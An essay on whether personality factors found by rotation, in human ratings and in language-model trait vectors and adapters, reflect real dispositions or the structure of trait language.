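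*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) disputes the claim that data can't determine the rotation, arguing that varimax can recover the true axes under certain conditions. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) specifies that the factors must be independent of one another and leptokurtic, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Two independent normal factors of equal spread form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, while leptokurtic factors form something like a star, with arms along the true axes. This shape can be seen in the full data but can't be seen in the correlations. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) relies on the same conditions to look for concepts inside CLIP, a model that links images with text.

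The reply is correct, but it makes the choice of list matter even more. If the 20 markers for one of Goldberg's factors had loadings of 1 or −1 on it and the other 80 had loadings of 0, the kurtosis of the loadings would be 5, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The words in a list like this lie along a few axes because a psychologist chose them that way. Varimax may then find the psychologist's axes even if the traits people or models can have are spread evenly in every direction.

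### Five factors from the adapters

The project rotated its five factors with oblimin and compared each one with an idealised target for each Big Five factor. In each target, the markers for one end of the factor are +1, those for the other end are −1, and all other words are 0. The table shows Tucker's congruence with each target. The last column uses an evaluative target, in which every marker is +1 or −1 depending on its end of the factor.

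| Adapter factor | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional Stability | Intellect | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.05 | 0.66 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Competence | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Fearful withdrawal | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Arousal | 0.54 | 0.08 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Imagination | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

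(The positive end of Fearful withdrawal is the bold one, which is why its congruence with Emotional Stability is positive.)

Each factor has a different best match, but the best congruences range from 0.41 to 0.68, well below the 0.85 that counts as fair. That threshold is meant for comparing two sets of actual loadings, and a target made only of ones and zeros is harder to match. Even so, these factors don't strictly reproduce the Big Five.

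Part of the shortfall comes from the direction of two axes, Fearful withdrawal and Arousal, which each combine Extraversion with Emotional Stability. According to the website, they can be read as a rotation of the same plane. A rough calculation from the table shows that, if the two columns of loadings are close to perpendicular, turning both axes by about 35 degrees would raise the match with Extraversion from 0.54 to about 0.63 and the match with Emotional Stability from 0.41 to about 0.53. The model would fit just as well, and the two factors would have more familiar names. But both figures would still be well below 0.85, so rotation explains only part of the shortfall.

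The project also trained ten adapters directly on descriptions of the high and low ends of the Big Five traits. The high-neuroticism adapter was closest to Fearful withdrawal, and the low-neuroticism adapter was closest to Arousal. This fits the idea that Emotional Stability runs between the two.

To measure chance congruence, the team trained another 100 adapters and gave each trait name the training pairs of a different trait. Parallel analysis at the reference size retained eight factors, but their best congruence with any Big Five target was 0.24. The congruences in the real data are therefore well above those produced with the wrong labels.

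When the team relabelled these adapters by the traits they had actually learned, the five factors matched the originals at between 0.98 and 1.00. This match is weaker evidence of replication than it seems, because the team had trained both sets on the same files from the same random starting point, so near-identical adapters were to be expected. Factor analysis also doesn't use trait names, so moving the names could hardly have destroyed the factors. The result does show that the five factors remain when the 34 extra traits are removed.

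### A general factor of goodness

Suppose psychologists score five personality scales so that high scores are always desirable, and every pair of scales correlates at 0.3. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the other four are 0.7. The first component explains 44 per cent of the variance and weights the five scales equally, so it looks like a dimension of general goodness. No single scale explains as much, because a direction between several correlated groups of traits picks up variance from all of them. This is why the first axis in an unrotated analysis is often broad and evaluative.

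Some psychologists believe that such an axis describes a real difference among people, which they call the general factor of personality. Janek Musek named it the Big One. Its defenders can point to a 2010 meta-analysis of 144,117 people that linked the factor to supervisors' ratings of job performance.

Critics attribute most of it to the way people fill in questionnaires. Someone who likes herself, or the person she is rating, may give higher marks for every good quality. The blog Replication Index cites work by DeYoung in 2006 and by Anusic and colleagues in 2009 which found that different raters don't agree about who has more of this general goodness, as they should if it were a trait that others could see. In the blog's own analysis of a 100-item questionnaire, an evaluative factor loaded on all five scales, with absolute loadings between 0.36 and 0.41. That factor alone would produce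 an absolute correlation of about 0.15 between any two scales, and the observed ones were between 0.11 and 0.27.

The wording of questionnaire items can also affect whether an evaluative factor appears. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* found no support for such a factor in a questionnaire with neutrally worded items, but found a rather strong one in all the others it tested. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* also attributes a higher-order factor to wording. In the first study, a model with a general personality factor and a model with an evaluative factor fitted almost equally well, so we can't use statistical fit to tell whether the factor reflects personality or bias, just as we can't use it to choose a rotation.

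Even the direction of scoring can create a general factor. In slides on the Personality Project website, William Revelle and Joshua Wilt take 24 variables spaced evenly around a circle, which by construction have no general factor. Omega, which estimates how much of the variance in a total score comes from a general factor, is 0.03 for these variables. After they reverse the scoring of 12 variables, omega is 0.85. The reversal moves all the variables into one half of the circle, so most of them now correlate positively. Scoring a questionnaire so that high scores are always good could have the same effect. Revelle and Wilt's answer to whether there is a general factor of personality is "Probably not". In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) complains more generally that psychologists treat such factors as real things without examining whether they are useful.

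The evidence for rating bias looks stronger to me than the evidence for a real general trait, though the job-performance result suggests that bias may not be the full explanation.

No person rated the adapters, so an evaluative axis among them can't come from a rater's good opinion. But the model that wrote the training answers may have had a similar bias.

Before rotation, one of the five adapter factors had a congruence of 0.585 with the evaluative target. After oblimin rotation, the highest congruence was 0.315. A perfect Big Five factor would score 0.447, because its 20 markers are a fifth of the 100 words in the target and √0.2 is 0.447. All five rotated factors are therefore less evaluative than a perfect Big Five factor. In an earlier run of the project with 100 adapters, the congruence fell similarly, from 0.82 to 0.57.

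The evaluative direction is still present after rotation, because rotation changes the axes within a space but not the space itself. The squares of the five evaluative congruences in the table add up to about 0.34, and the square root of that is 0.58. If the loadings of the five factors are roughly perpendicular, 0.58 is the best match that any direction in their space can have with the evaluative target, and it is almost exactly the figure for the single factor before rotation. Oblimin spread the same evaluative content over four factors. Whether a broad good–bad axis appears therefore depends partly on whether the factors are rotated.

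The evaluative factor was also only the fourth of the five before rotation. The largest principal component explains about 12.5 per cent of the variance and runs from emotional flooding to composure. The persona-curvature wiki's *PC1* reports that it has a cosine of 0.82 with Agreeableness and −0.70 with Conscientiousness, so one end is warm but careless. An unrotated first component often blends several traits, but the traits at one end need not all be desirable.

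### Naming unrotated components

Most of the studies of roles, traits and emotions name principal components without rotating them. Rotation wouldn't change the distances between roles or the total variance that a fixed set of components explains, so Lu and colleagues would still need as many dimensions to cover 70 per cent of the variance among their role vectors. But it would change how much of that variance each axis explains, and it might change the axes' names.

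The default Assistant is extreme on the first role component but not on the next nine. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two components, the Assistant might be only moderately far out on both. It would still lie at the edge of the cloud, because its position among the roles would be the same, but it would no longer match a single axis so neatly. The contrast vector that Lu and colleagues used for most of their experiments avoids this problem because it isn't a component.

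Rotating the axes of the emotion vectors by 45 degrees would replace valence and arousal with one axis from gloom to excitement and another from calm to fear or anger. Both pairs of axes describe the same plane. The vectors for these 171 words vary most along valence, which supports calling it the main dimension, but researchers need other evidence to show that the model uses valence as a variable rather than the rotated axes.

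Steering can't easily show which way the axes should point, because researchers can steer along rotated axes as well as the original ones. Any weighted sum of adapters is itself a change to the weights, and any weighted sum of concept vectors is a direction that researchers can add to the activations. Prediction can't easily settle the question either. In a simulation in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026), the second axis after a varimax rotation helped predict new data, although it was barely closer to the direction the researchers had planted than a random axis would be. The paper also warns that a significant result for a whole set of components doesn't make each rotated axis significant on its own.

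Agreement between different kinds of measurement is more informative. The adapter team also gave the unmodified model each trait description as a system prompt and recorded its activations. Without any further rotation, the traits' positions on the five rotated factors in the weights correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with their positions on the corresponding factors in the activations. When the team rotated the two spaces into alignment, the match explained 74 per cent of the variance for factor positions and 54 per cent for principal components. This is some reason to prefer the rotated axes here, though both measurements used the same trait descriptions.

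## Whether the axes belong to the thing described or to the language

Choosing a rotation settles how to describe a set of correlations, but not where the correlations come from. Suppose people who get high ratings on *warm* also tend to get high ratings on *kind*. The resulting axis could describe any of these:

1. **The person.** People who behave warmly also tend to behave kindly.
2. **The describer's beliefs.** Raters assume that warm people are kind, and mark someone as kind because she struck them as warm. Psychologists call a set of such assumptions an implicit personality theory.
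3. **The meanings of the words.** Many of the same acts count as both warm and kind, so anyone who uses the two words correctly will often apply them to the same people.

More than one of these can be true at once. A rater's beliefs about which qualities occur together are easy to confuse with similarities in what the words mean. *Rich* and *arrogant* mean quite different things, yet a rater may expect the same person to be both.

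For a language model, the person described corresponds to the model itself, with the tendencies it shows when nobody has asked it to play a character. The describer's beliefs correspond to what the model has learned from text about which traits occur together in characters.

### Ratings of near-strangers

In 1966 Frank Passini and Warren Norman had students rate one another on the 20 scales that Norman had chosen from Cattell's variables. The students had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk. Their ratings produced five factors much like those found in ratings by people who knew each other well.

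A student can see whether a stranger smiles or dresses neatly, but not whether he is responsible or persevering. Much of the structure must therefore have come from the students' beliefs or the meanings of the words. Norman had also chosen four clear scales for each factor, so a factor would appear if the students simply treated its four scales as similar.

This weakens a common argument for the five factors. If strangers' ratings have the same structure as friends' ratings, finding that structure again in a new sample of raters is poor evidence that it comes from the people rated. The raters' beliefs may still be accurate. Someone who has learned from experience that tidy people are usually responsible will produce the same correlation when rating friends and strangers.

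### The systematic distortion hypothesis

The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade went further. They argued that when people rate others from memory, they replace the actual relations among behaviours with similarities in meaning. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, summarise the seven studies behind this claim. In each study, observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and then rated the same people from memory. Judges also rated how similar the behaviour categories were in meaning. Each of the three methods gives a table of relations among the same categories, so the tables can be correlated entry by entry.

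The ratings from memory correlated with the similarities of meaning at 0.75 on average. The recorded behaviour correlated with the similarities of meaning at only 0.26, and with the ratings from memory at about 0.25.

In Theodore Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp, the correlations among five behaviours that suggest extraversion averaged 0.16 in the records and 0.76 in the later ratings. In the records, boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval were hardly more likely than others to spend a lot of time talking at the table (a correlation of 0.08), but in the ratings the two behaviours correlated at 0.92.

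Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organised into traits. They thought that observers confuse how similar two behaviours are with how likely one person is to show both.

### How the observers recorded behaviour

Romer and Revelle reply that the observers' records were at fault. In most of these studies an observer filed each act under the one category that fitted it best, so an act recorded as *advising* didn't also count as *suggesting*. If there are eight categories and the observer sees one act of each kind, every pair of categories correlates at −1/7, or −0.14, even if two of them are nearly synonyms. The later ratings didn't have this restriction, because the observers rated each person on every category.

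They tested this with eight graduate students, who read 32 sentences about eight imaginary men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Each man behaved consistently. Four students picked the best of eight trait words for every sentence, while the other four rated every sentence on all eight words. Everyone then rated the men from memory. The table gives the average correlations between the resulting tables of relations.

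| How students recorded each act | Record and memory | Record and meaning | Memory and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight words | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Rating on all eight words | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The students who picked one word reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern, but it vanished for those who rated every word. So the recording method can create the appearance of distortion. It is less certain that it did so in the original studies, because this experiment had only eight participants. They also read sentences that already described people in trait words, such as one calling Rick self-confident, instead of watching people behave.

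Some of the original evidence was also weak. One study videotaped the behaviour of four members of a family. A correlation across four people is mostly noise, so the low correlation of 0.22 between behaviour and memory is little evidence about anyone's memory.

*Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (1987) describes a better test with real behaviour. The researchers filmed eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched each discussion and then estimated how often each man had shown 16 kinds of behaviour. Four others classified each act while watching, two by choosing a single category and two by rating how well the act fitted each of the 16. The ratings agreed substantially better with the estimates from memory than the single-category choices did. *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (Borkenau and Ostendorf, 1987) reports that, for the same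 discussions, people's beliefs about which behaviours go together accurately reflected the correlations in the records.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that raters invent the structure. But the proposed explanation is "systematic overlap", meaning that one act can belong to several categories. If praising a colleague counts as both warm and kind, the two words will correlate even in an accurate record. The correlation then depends on what the words mean, but it is not an error, and people still differ in how often they praise their colleagues.

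In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade distinguish verbs for behaviour from trait adjectives, and hypothesise that similarity of meaning doesn't affect the verbs. If they are right, the trait adjectives that Big Five research relies on are more vulnerable to this effect.

### Agreement, outcomes and twins

Different raters agree moderately about where a person falls on an axis, which they should not do if the axis existed only in their minds. In McCrae and Costa's study of 738 peer ratings of 275 adults, agreement among peers ranged from 0.30 to 0.65 across the five factors. The correlations between average peer ratings and self-ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.62.

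Agreement about people is different from agreement about structure. In *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), students in 50 cultures used a standard questionnaire to describe 11,985 people they knew well. The structure found in American self-ratings was clear in most cultures and recognisable in all. But Passini and Norman's students also reproduced the usual structure when rating people they barely knew.

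Agreement between raters shows that their ratings contain information about the person, but some of the correlation between traits may still come from beliefs the raters share. Suppose two raters can both see how warm people are, and their warmth ratings correlate at 0.5. Neither has any evidence about kindness, but both believe that warm people tend to be kind, so each guesses kindness from warmth. Within each rater's answers, the two traits correlate at 0.8. One rater's *warm* ratings will then correlate with the other's *kind* ratings at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

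Predicting life outcomes is similarly limited as evidence. In 2019 Christopher Soto published new tests of 78 reported links between Big Five traits and outcomes such as job performance and relationship satisfaction. About 87 per cent replicated, with effects typically 77 per cent as large as the originals. A score based purely on word meanings could not predict such outcomes. But a score can be useful even if its parts don't belong together. A credit score, for example, can combine unrelated habits.

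Twin studies give stronger evidence that the differences lie in people. In 2001 Peter Borkenau and colleagues reported on 168 identical and 132 fraternal pairs of twins they had filmed in 15 settings. The 120 judges who rated the twins from the films had never met them, and no judge saw both members of a pair, so a judge's opinion of one twin could not affect the rating of the other. The team attributed about 40 per cent of the variation to genes. This result establishes that people differ on the traits, but not that the traits divide into five groups.

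Researchers have also found the five factors by factor-analysing the genetic correlations between traits. Sanjay Srivastava points out that those correlations came from people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Identical twins' answers could reflect both a tendency they inherited and a belief they share about which other traits go with it.

Srivastava, in *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions*, accepts that research has disproved the idea that personality structure exists only in the rater's mind. He compares traits to colours. Wavelengths of light exist whether or not anyone sees them, but the relations among colours also depend on the perceiver. To his knowledge, nobody has recovered the five factors without relying on human perception at some point. Even studies of behaviour used categories that researchers wrote to make sense to observers.

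He also tells of two graduate students who wanted to find the basic dimensions of social perception. They planned to sample the words people use to describe one another, collect ratings on those words and factor-analyse the ratings. The Big Five came from much the same procedure, but when a personality psychologist suggested using it, the students objected that they weren't studying personality. Others repeated the suggestion, the students kept dismissing it, and each side became convinced that the other wasn't listening.

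Srivastava's position seems the best supported. The five factors summarise how people perceive real differences between one another, and the perceivers influence how those differences are grouped.

### Adjectives in a model trained on text

Researchers can use a language model to look for the structure in text, without collecting ratings of people. Cutler and Condon used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model trained to fill in missing words. They gave it sentences that began "Those close to me say I have a" and continued with two blanks, then one of the 435 adjectives, then the word "personality". The model represents each blank as a vector of 1,024 numbers, from which it predicts the missing word. Cutler and Condon averaged the two blanks' vectors to get one vector per adjective. If the model predicts similar words for the blanks before *kind* and *generous*, the two adjectives will have similar vectors.

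Cutler and Condon then compared the principal components of these vectors with those of the human ratings. The first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. The first has words like *amiable*, *sincere* and *generous* at one end. The second separates *impetuous* and *excitable* from *sedate* and *restrained*, and the third separates *exacting* and *strict* from *lax* and *gullible*. The three components resemble Agreeableness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness.

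No clear Neuroticism or Intellect factor emerged. The fourth component mixed the two, with *emotional* and *melancholic* alongside *philosophical*, and only seven words loaded mainly on the fifth. None of the 18 models that Cutler and Condon tried recovered either factor as a separate component.

The first three components persisted through most changes to the procedure. They appeared in seven of eight differently worded sentences, including one about in-laws and one about a girl growing up. They also appeared with 83 words from a learner's dictionary, with Goldberg's 1,710 adjectives and with nearly all of Allport and Odbert's 18,000 words. The choice of model mattered more. A model trained to detect abusive comments gave a single component, presumably whether a word was nasty. When the team gave a multilingual model the adjectives in English and Spanish together, the first component separated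 the English words from the Spanish ones, so it was plainly an axis of the language rather than a trait.

The correlations between individual pairs of words also matched well. Cutler and Condon write that about 96 per cent of the statistically significant correlations in the human ratings had the same sign in the model, but they seem to have divided by the wrong total. The mismatches make up 4.5 per cent of all pairs, and fewer than half of all pairs were significant, so the agreement can be at most about 91 per cent, which is still high.

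They conclude that most of what raters share is the semantic structure of the words, and that psychologists could study this structure directly. They distinguish their claim from Shweder and D'Andrade's. Under the lexical hypothesis, ratings should resemble the structure of the language because the language developed to describe people, so the resemblance is a success of the ratings rather than a sign of bias.

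But the same resemblance would appear if people's beliefs about personality had shaped both the ratings and the text. DeBERTa learned from books, web pages and Wikipedia, written by people with the same implicit personality theories as the students who fill in questionnaires. Training on more text reduces noise, but doesn't remove an assumption that nearly all the writers share.

Cutler and Condon take the absence of Neuroticism and Intellect as a reason to doubt that they belong among the few most basic dimensions. The two factors could equally reflect something about people that the ratings capture and the model's word similarities lack. Other work with language models suggests a simpler explanation, that Cutler and Condon's method missed them. In 2024 Joseph Suh and colleagues applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to the log-probabilities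 that a language model assigned to trait adjectives as the next word. They reported factors corresponding to all of the Big Five, which together explained 74.3 per cent of the variance. Their study was an early one to derive personality factors from a chatbot-style model without giving it a questionnaire, though it used the model's output and not its activations.

Older word vectors, which ignore context, also contain some of the structure. In *Semantic Factor Analysis*, Müller (2026) sorted the vectors of 50 Big Five adjectives into five groups, and 52 per cent of the words landed in the group for their own factor. Random groups, each named after its most common factor, would score perhaps 35 to 40 per cent, so the result is modestly better than chance. The score was lowest for agreeableness, at 30 per cent.

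### Scales from fictional characters

Geng and colleagues studied a newer kind of model, the chatbot Qwen. Its 385 trait vectors matched human ratings at 0.77, or 0.71 without near-synonyms, which is the most detailed evidence that a chatbot's activations reflect how people group traits. Most scales also matched individually. The researchers correlated each scale's relations to all the others in the model with its relations in the human ratings, and the median correlation was 0.80. The best scale was empath–psychopath at 0.92, and the worst included Coke–Pepsi at 0.10 and activist–nonpartisan at −0.14.

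The two main components, intellectual competence and social warmth, resemble two axes that Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968 in people's judgements of how trait words relate. One axis ran from socially good to socially bad, and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. People were judging traits in general, not behaviour they had observed, so a match with these axes is a match with people's beliefs or with the meanings of words.

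The same is true of the human ratings in Geng and colleagues' study, because the people rated were fictional. Petyr Baelish has no behaviour apart from what writers and actors gave him. If writers believe that cunning people are cold, they will make their cunning characters cold, and an accurate audience will rate them that way.

A separate problem is that the character names in the prompts came from the same ratings that the model's vectors were later compared with. The prompts named the five characters whom volunteers had rated closest to each end of a scale. The table shows how well the vectors matched the ratings for the 220 scales that worked with all three kinds of prompt.

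| What the prompt gave | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 |

A simple model shows how names could raise the match. Treat the vector for scale i as tᵢ + cᵢ, where tᵢ comes from the trait words and scenarios, and cᵢ from the characters. The similarity of two scales then depends on

(tᵢ + cᵢ) · (tⱼ + cⱼ) = tᵢ · tⱼ + cᵢ · cⱼ + tᵢ · cⱼ + cᵢ · tⱼ

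If volunteers rated the same characters as both cunning and ruthless, the two scales will share character names, and cᵢ · cⱼ will be large. This would happen even if the model portrayed Baelish wrongly, as long as it portrayed him the same way each time. The 877 characters filled 3,850 places in the prompts, so each character was used for more than four scale ends on average.

Names also helped for a legitimate reason, because the model often gave answers too mild to use when it was told only to be cruel or dishonest. Among 54 scales with a harmful end, 18 had too few usable answers at that end with the trait alone, five with the character alone, and none with both. Across all the scales, the trait alone gave enough usable answers for 63 per cent, and the trait and character together for 96 per cent. Every row of the table covers the same 220 scales, so the missing scales don't explain the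 differences in it, but clearer answers might explain some of those differences.

Geng and colleagues checked whether the vectors depended on particular characters. Two vectors for the same scale, made with different pairs of characters, had a median correlation of 0.595, while correlations between vectors for different scales averaged almost exactly zero. The vectors clearly contain something specific to each trait. But this check can't remove the bias entirely, because the five most cunning characters may all be ruthless too. The safer figure for judging whether the model has learned how traits relate is 0.635, which is still far above chance.

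### Reading a character from dialogue

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the vectors work on text that the model didn't write. They collected at least 300 words of dialogue from Wikiquote for each of 256 characters whose names they had not used in the prompts. They ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged the activations, and correlated the average with all 385 trait vectors. They then compared the character's resulting profile across the scales with the human ratings.

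The median correlation between the two profiles was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95 per cent of characters. On the 195 scales where the model's relations best matched the human ones, the median rose to 0.40. The correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* was 0.77. The quotations contained almost no trait words, so the method can't have worked by finding words like *ruthless* in the text.

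Among the failures, Little John from *Robin Hood* scored −0.51 because his blunt lines placed him at the cold end of scales where people rated him warm. Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious, while people saw him as a goof-off. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method picks up how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like. The failures also make it less likely that Qwen simply matched famous quotations to the character's reputation, since that should have worked well for Aladdin.

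The test doesn't separate agreement specific to each character from agreement common to most characters. Most main characters in fiction are probably rated as more dramatic than dull, and lines worth quoting are probably dramatic too, so a single average profile could agree somewhat with most characters' ratings. The team compared the result with random shuffles of the traits, which would remove both kinds of agreement. Shuffling the characters instead, so that Aladdin's lines are paired with Little John's ratings, would show how much of the 0.33 is specific to each character.

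If the result holds up, the vectors capture something about how traits appear in speech, beyond the wording of the original prompts. Geng and colleagues infer that the structure is latent in language and that other capable systems would learn it too. They tested only one model, but Cutler and Condon's results suggest the same conclusion.

### The training text and the trained weights

The project that trained 134 adapters on Qwen3.5-4B had made an earlier attempt in August 2026, which included a direct comparison with the text. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, a page of the project's notebook, describes 100 adapters, one for each of Goldberg's markers. The researchers trained them much as they later trained the 134, using pairs of replies that another language model had written to 214 prompts. The preferred reply in each pair showed the trait, the rejected one showed its opposite, and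 neither was allowed to name the trait. The researchers also extracted five factors.

Each of the Big Five factors had a different best match. But the structure might have passed from English to the model that wrote the replies, then into the replies themselves, and then into the weights of the model trained on them. To check, the team skipped the training and used a small sentence-embedding model to turn each reply into a vector. For each trait, they subtracted the average vector of the rejected replies from that of the preferred ones, then ran the same factor analysis on the results. The table gives the best congruence with each Big Five target.

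| Target | Adapter weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Agreeableness | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Emotional Stability | 0.704 | 0.593 |
| Intellect | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| Mean | 0.750 | 0.731 |

The text did almost as well as the weights, and neither reached 0.85 for any factor. The similarities among the traits matched at 0.911 between the two, so the close averages aren't a coincidence. The team repeated the training with the same text on Qwen3-4B, and the mean for the weights was 0.742. In the first model, the weights had a sizeable advantage only on Emotional Stability. That factor also has the most lopsided set of markers, with six for the stable end and 14 for the unstable end, and is the least reliable according to the notebook.

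Subtracting the rejected replies was essential because, with the preferred replies alone, even traits from opposite ends of a factor had an average similarity of 0.79. All the replies sounded like a helpful assistant. The researchers had predicted that the text would not show opposite traits as opposites, but they recorded that they were wrong and concluded instead that the adapters "faithfully encode the structure of their training text".

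Retraining from different random starting points supports this conclusion. Two adapters for the same trait pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine of about 0.013. But the pattern of similarities among the 100 traits, which was already present in the text, hardly changed, with correlations above 0.995.

The text baseline also includes learned structure, because the sentence-embedding model was trained on a great deal of English. It may represent *kind* replies and *warm* replies as similar for reasons beyond shared words. The comparison shows that two different models extract nearly the same structure from these texts. A simple word count would show how much of that structure is present in the word choice alone, much as Hollowell's averaged word embeddings did for emotions.

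It is also doubtful that the adapters changed the model's character much. A judge that didn't know which model wrote each reply compared the adapters' replies with the original model's, and picked the adapter's as showing more of the trait 67 per cent of the time (chance is 50). For Conscientiousness the figure was 54 per cent, perhaps because a single reply can't show punctuality or tidiness. The notebook calls the adapters "weak persona directions that become personas when amplified".

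A direction that comes from the training text can still have a large effect on the model. The first principal component separated desirable traits from undesirable ones. When the team pushed the model towards the undesirable end with four times the strength of one adapter, its average alignment score, assigned by a judge model, fell from 8.0 to 5.1. A control direction made from the same adapters, with the main components removed, left the score at 7.8.

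### Learned trait language and the model's own dispositions

Qwen learned which traits people group together, even though nobody gave it a table of correlations between traits and the vectors for different scales came from separate sets of answers. This finding is useful in practice. If the directions for two traits overlap, someone who trains or steers a model towards one should check for changes in the other.

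Whether a model's own dispositions vary along these axes is a separate question. An actor may know how a cold, brilliant villain differs from a warm, foolish sidekick, and play both well. Someone who analyzed the performances could recover competence and warmth as the main dimensions of the parts, but would learn little about whether the actor varies more from day to day in warmth than in punctuality.

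Geng and colleagues asked for performances and measured how they differed. In the adapter project, the researchers decided in advance that the model should differ along 100 trait words, then found that the differences resembled those words. Neither group let a model vary on its own and then measured which tendencies changed together. In Cutler and Condon's study, DeBERTa had no character to vary, but it still produced three of the five factors.

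Lu and colleagues steered models along such a direction, which shows that it can affect what a model writes. They also found similar components in a base model, which suggests that its origins lie in pre-training. Both results are to be expected if a model has learned from text how characters differ.

Evidence from outside the language of traits shows that personality ratings are partly about the people rated. Independent judges agree about the same person, scores predict what happens to that person years later, and identical twins resemble each other even when different strangers rate them. This evidence does not fully separate the structure of personality from what the raters contribute. The studies of trait vectors and adapters do not yet have comparable evidence about models' unprompted behaviour. Until they do, the simplest interpretation is that their axes describe what the models have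 learned about how people write about character.

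## Choosing a list and testing the axes it yields

Researchers have to choose some roles or words to study a model's characters, but they can choose them by a rule that other people could apply. They can also measure how far the axes move when those roles or words change. Much of this takes little compute. For example, once the concept vectors exist, rerunning a principal component analysis on half of them takes seconds.

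### What the list is a sample of

In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that experimenters took care to test many people, but only in a few invented situations. He proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations from the environment they want to draw conclusions about, just as they sample people from a population. To study how well people judge size, he had someone accompany a student through her ordinary day and ask her, at irregular moments, to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

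For a language model, the population might be the characters that users ask a chatbot to play, the characters in published fiction, or the adjectives that English speakers use about one another. Each would give a different list, and each list's first component could be correct for its own population. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 that gave language models invented personas, and found that the studies often underspecified the population of interest.

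*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* justifies its choice of traits better, citing literature in support of each of the 53. It groups them by setting, with 17 for clinicians, 8 for elementary education, 9 for AI agents and 19 for general use. Readers can check why a trait is on the list, but they can't tell how many relevant traits are missing.

Representative lists leave qualities that usually occur together, such as being a ghost and being theatrical, mixed on one axis. To separate the two, a researcher needs a systematic design with equal numbers of theatrical ghosts, matter-of-fact ghosts, theatrical accountants and matter-of-fact accountants. The sizes of the components then reflect the design, so they don't measure how much the characters people actually ask for vary in each quality.

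### Clark's argument about words

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark made a related argument about statistics. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and recognise the nouns faster. The usual test shows whether a new group of people would also be faster on these nouns. But a few of the chosen nouns may just happen to be easy, and they would be easy for the new group too, so the test doesn't support a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called drawing that conclusion the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

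His remedy was to treat the words as a second random sample. The researcher calculates the test statistic F twice, once to see whether the difference is consistent across people (F₁) and once to see whether it is consistent across words (F₂). A conservative value that allows for both is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 20 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is 60/23, or about 2.6, which would usually not be significant. Min F′ is always smaller than either F, so testing more people can't make up for having too few words.

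In the table of activations, extra stories and prompts correspond to extra people, and the items on the list correspond to Clark's words. Researchers rarely draw words at random, which is a fair objection to Clark because a formula for random samples then doesn't strictly apply. But a hand-picked list gives even less reason than a random one to expect the same result with other words.

### Rules for leaving items out

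The traits left out of a factor analysis can shape the axes as much as the traits included, so researchers should publish what they exclude. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) lists 24 traits and names the five it leaves out of its factor analysis because they measure reasoning style, epistemic style, safety behaviour or taste rather than personality. One of the five is whether the model helps when someone asks it to harm a particular person. The first of the three factors among the remaining traits combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence and a liking for risk. Developers would probably like to know whether willingness to harm belongs with these traits, but the analysis can't show this because it leaves that trait out. Since the exclusion is published, other researchers can rerun the analysis with the trait included.

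Lu and colleagues published a different kind of rule for their 240 traits. They kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of contrasting prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart on a 100-point scale of how strongly the trait showed. Such a rule can remove traits that a model has learned not to express. It seems to have removed none here, since they began with 240 traits and analysed 240 vectors.

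The project that trained 134 adapters left the decision to a language model. According to *Construction*, a page on the project's website, the team began with 140 words and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a character description for each. Claude could refuse a word that didn't name a disposition, and it refused nine. Three of these were Goldberg markers, which are established Big Five words. The team resubmitted them with the meanings they have in his inventory, and Claude accepted them. The other six came from a broader lexicon and stayed out as temporary states, which Norman had also excluded. The team apparently didn't resubmit those six.

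### Hand-made, model-written and sampled lists

A hand-made list takes the least work to make and is the easiest to doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents wrote a paper about personality directions in a model's weights, using the traits *formal*, *cheerful*, *verbose*, *cautious* and *technical*. A reviewer whose own team had worked on the question objected that the traits looked hand-picked and that the results didn't extend to ten traits, and recommended an existing set such as the Big Five.

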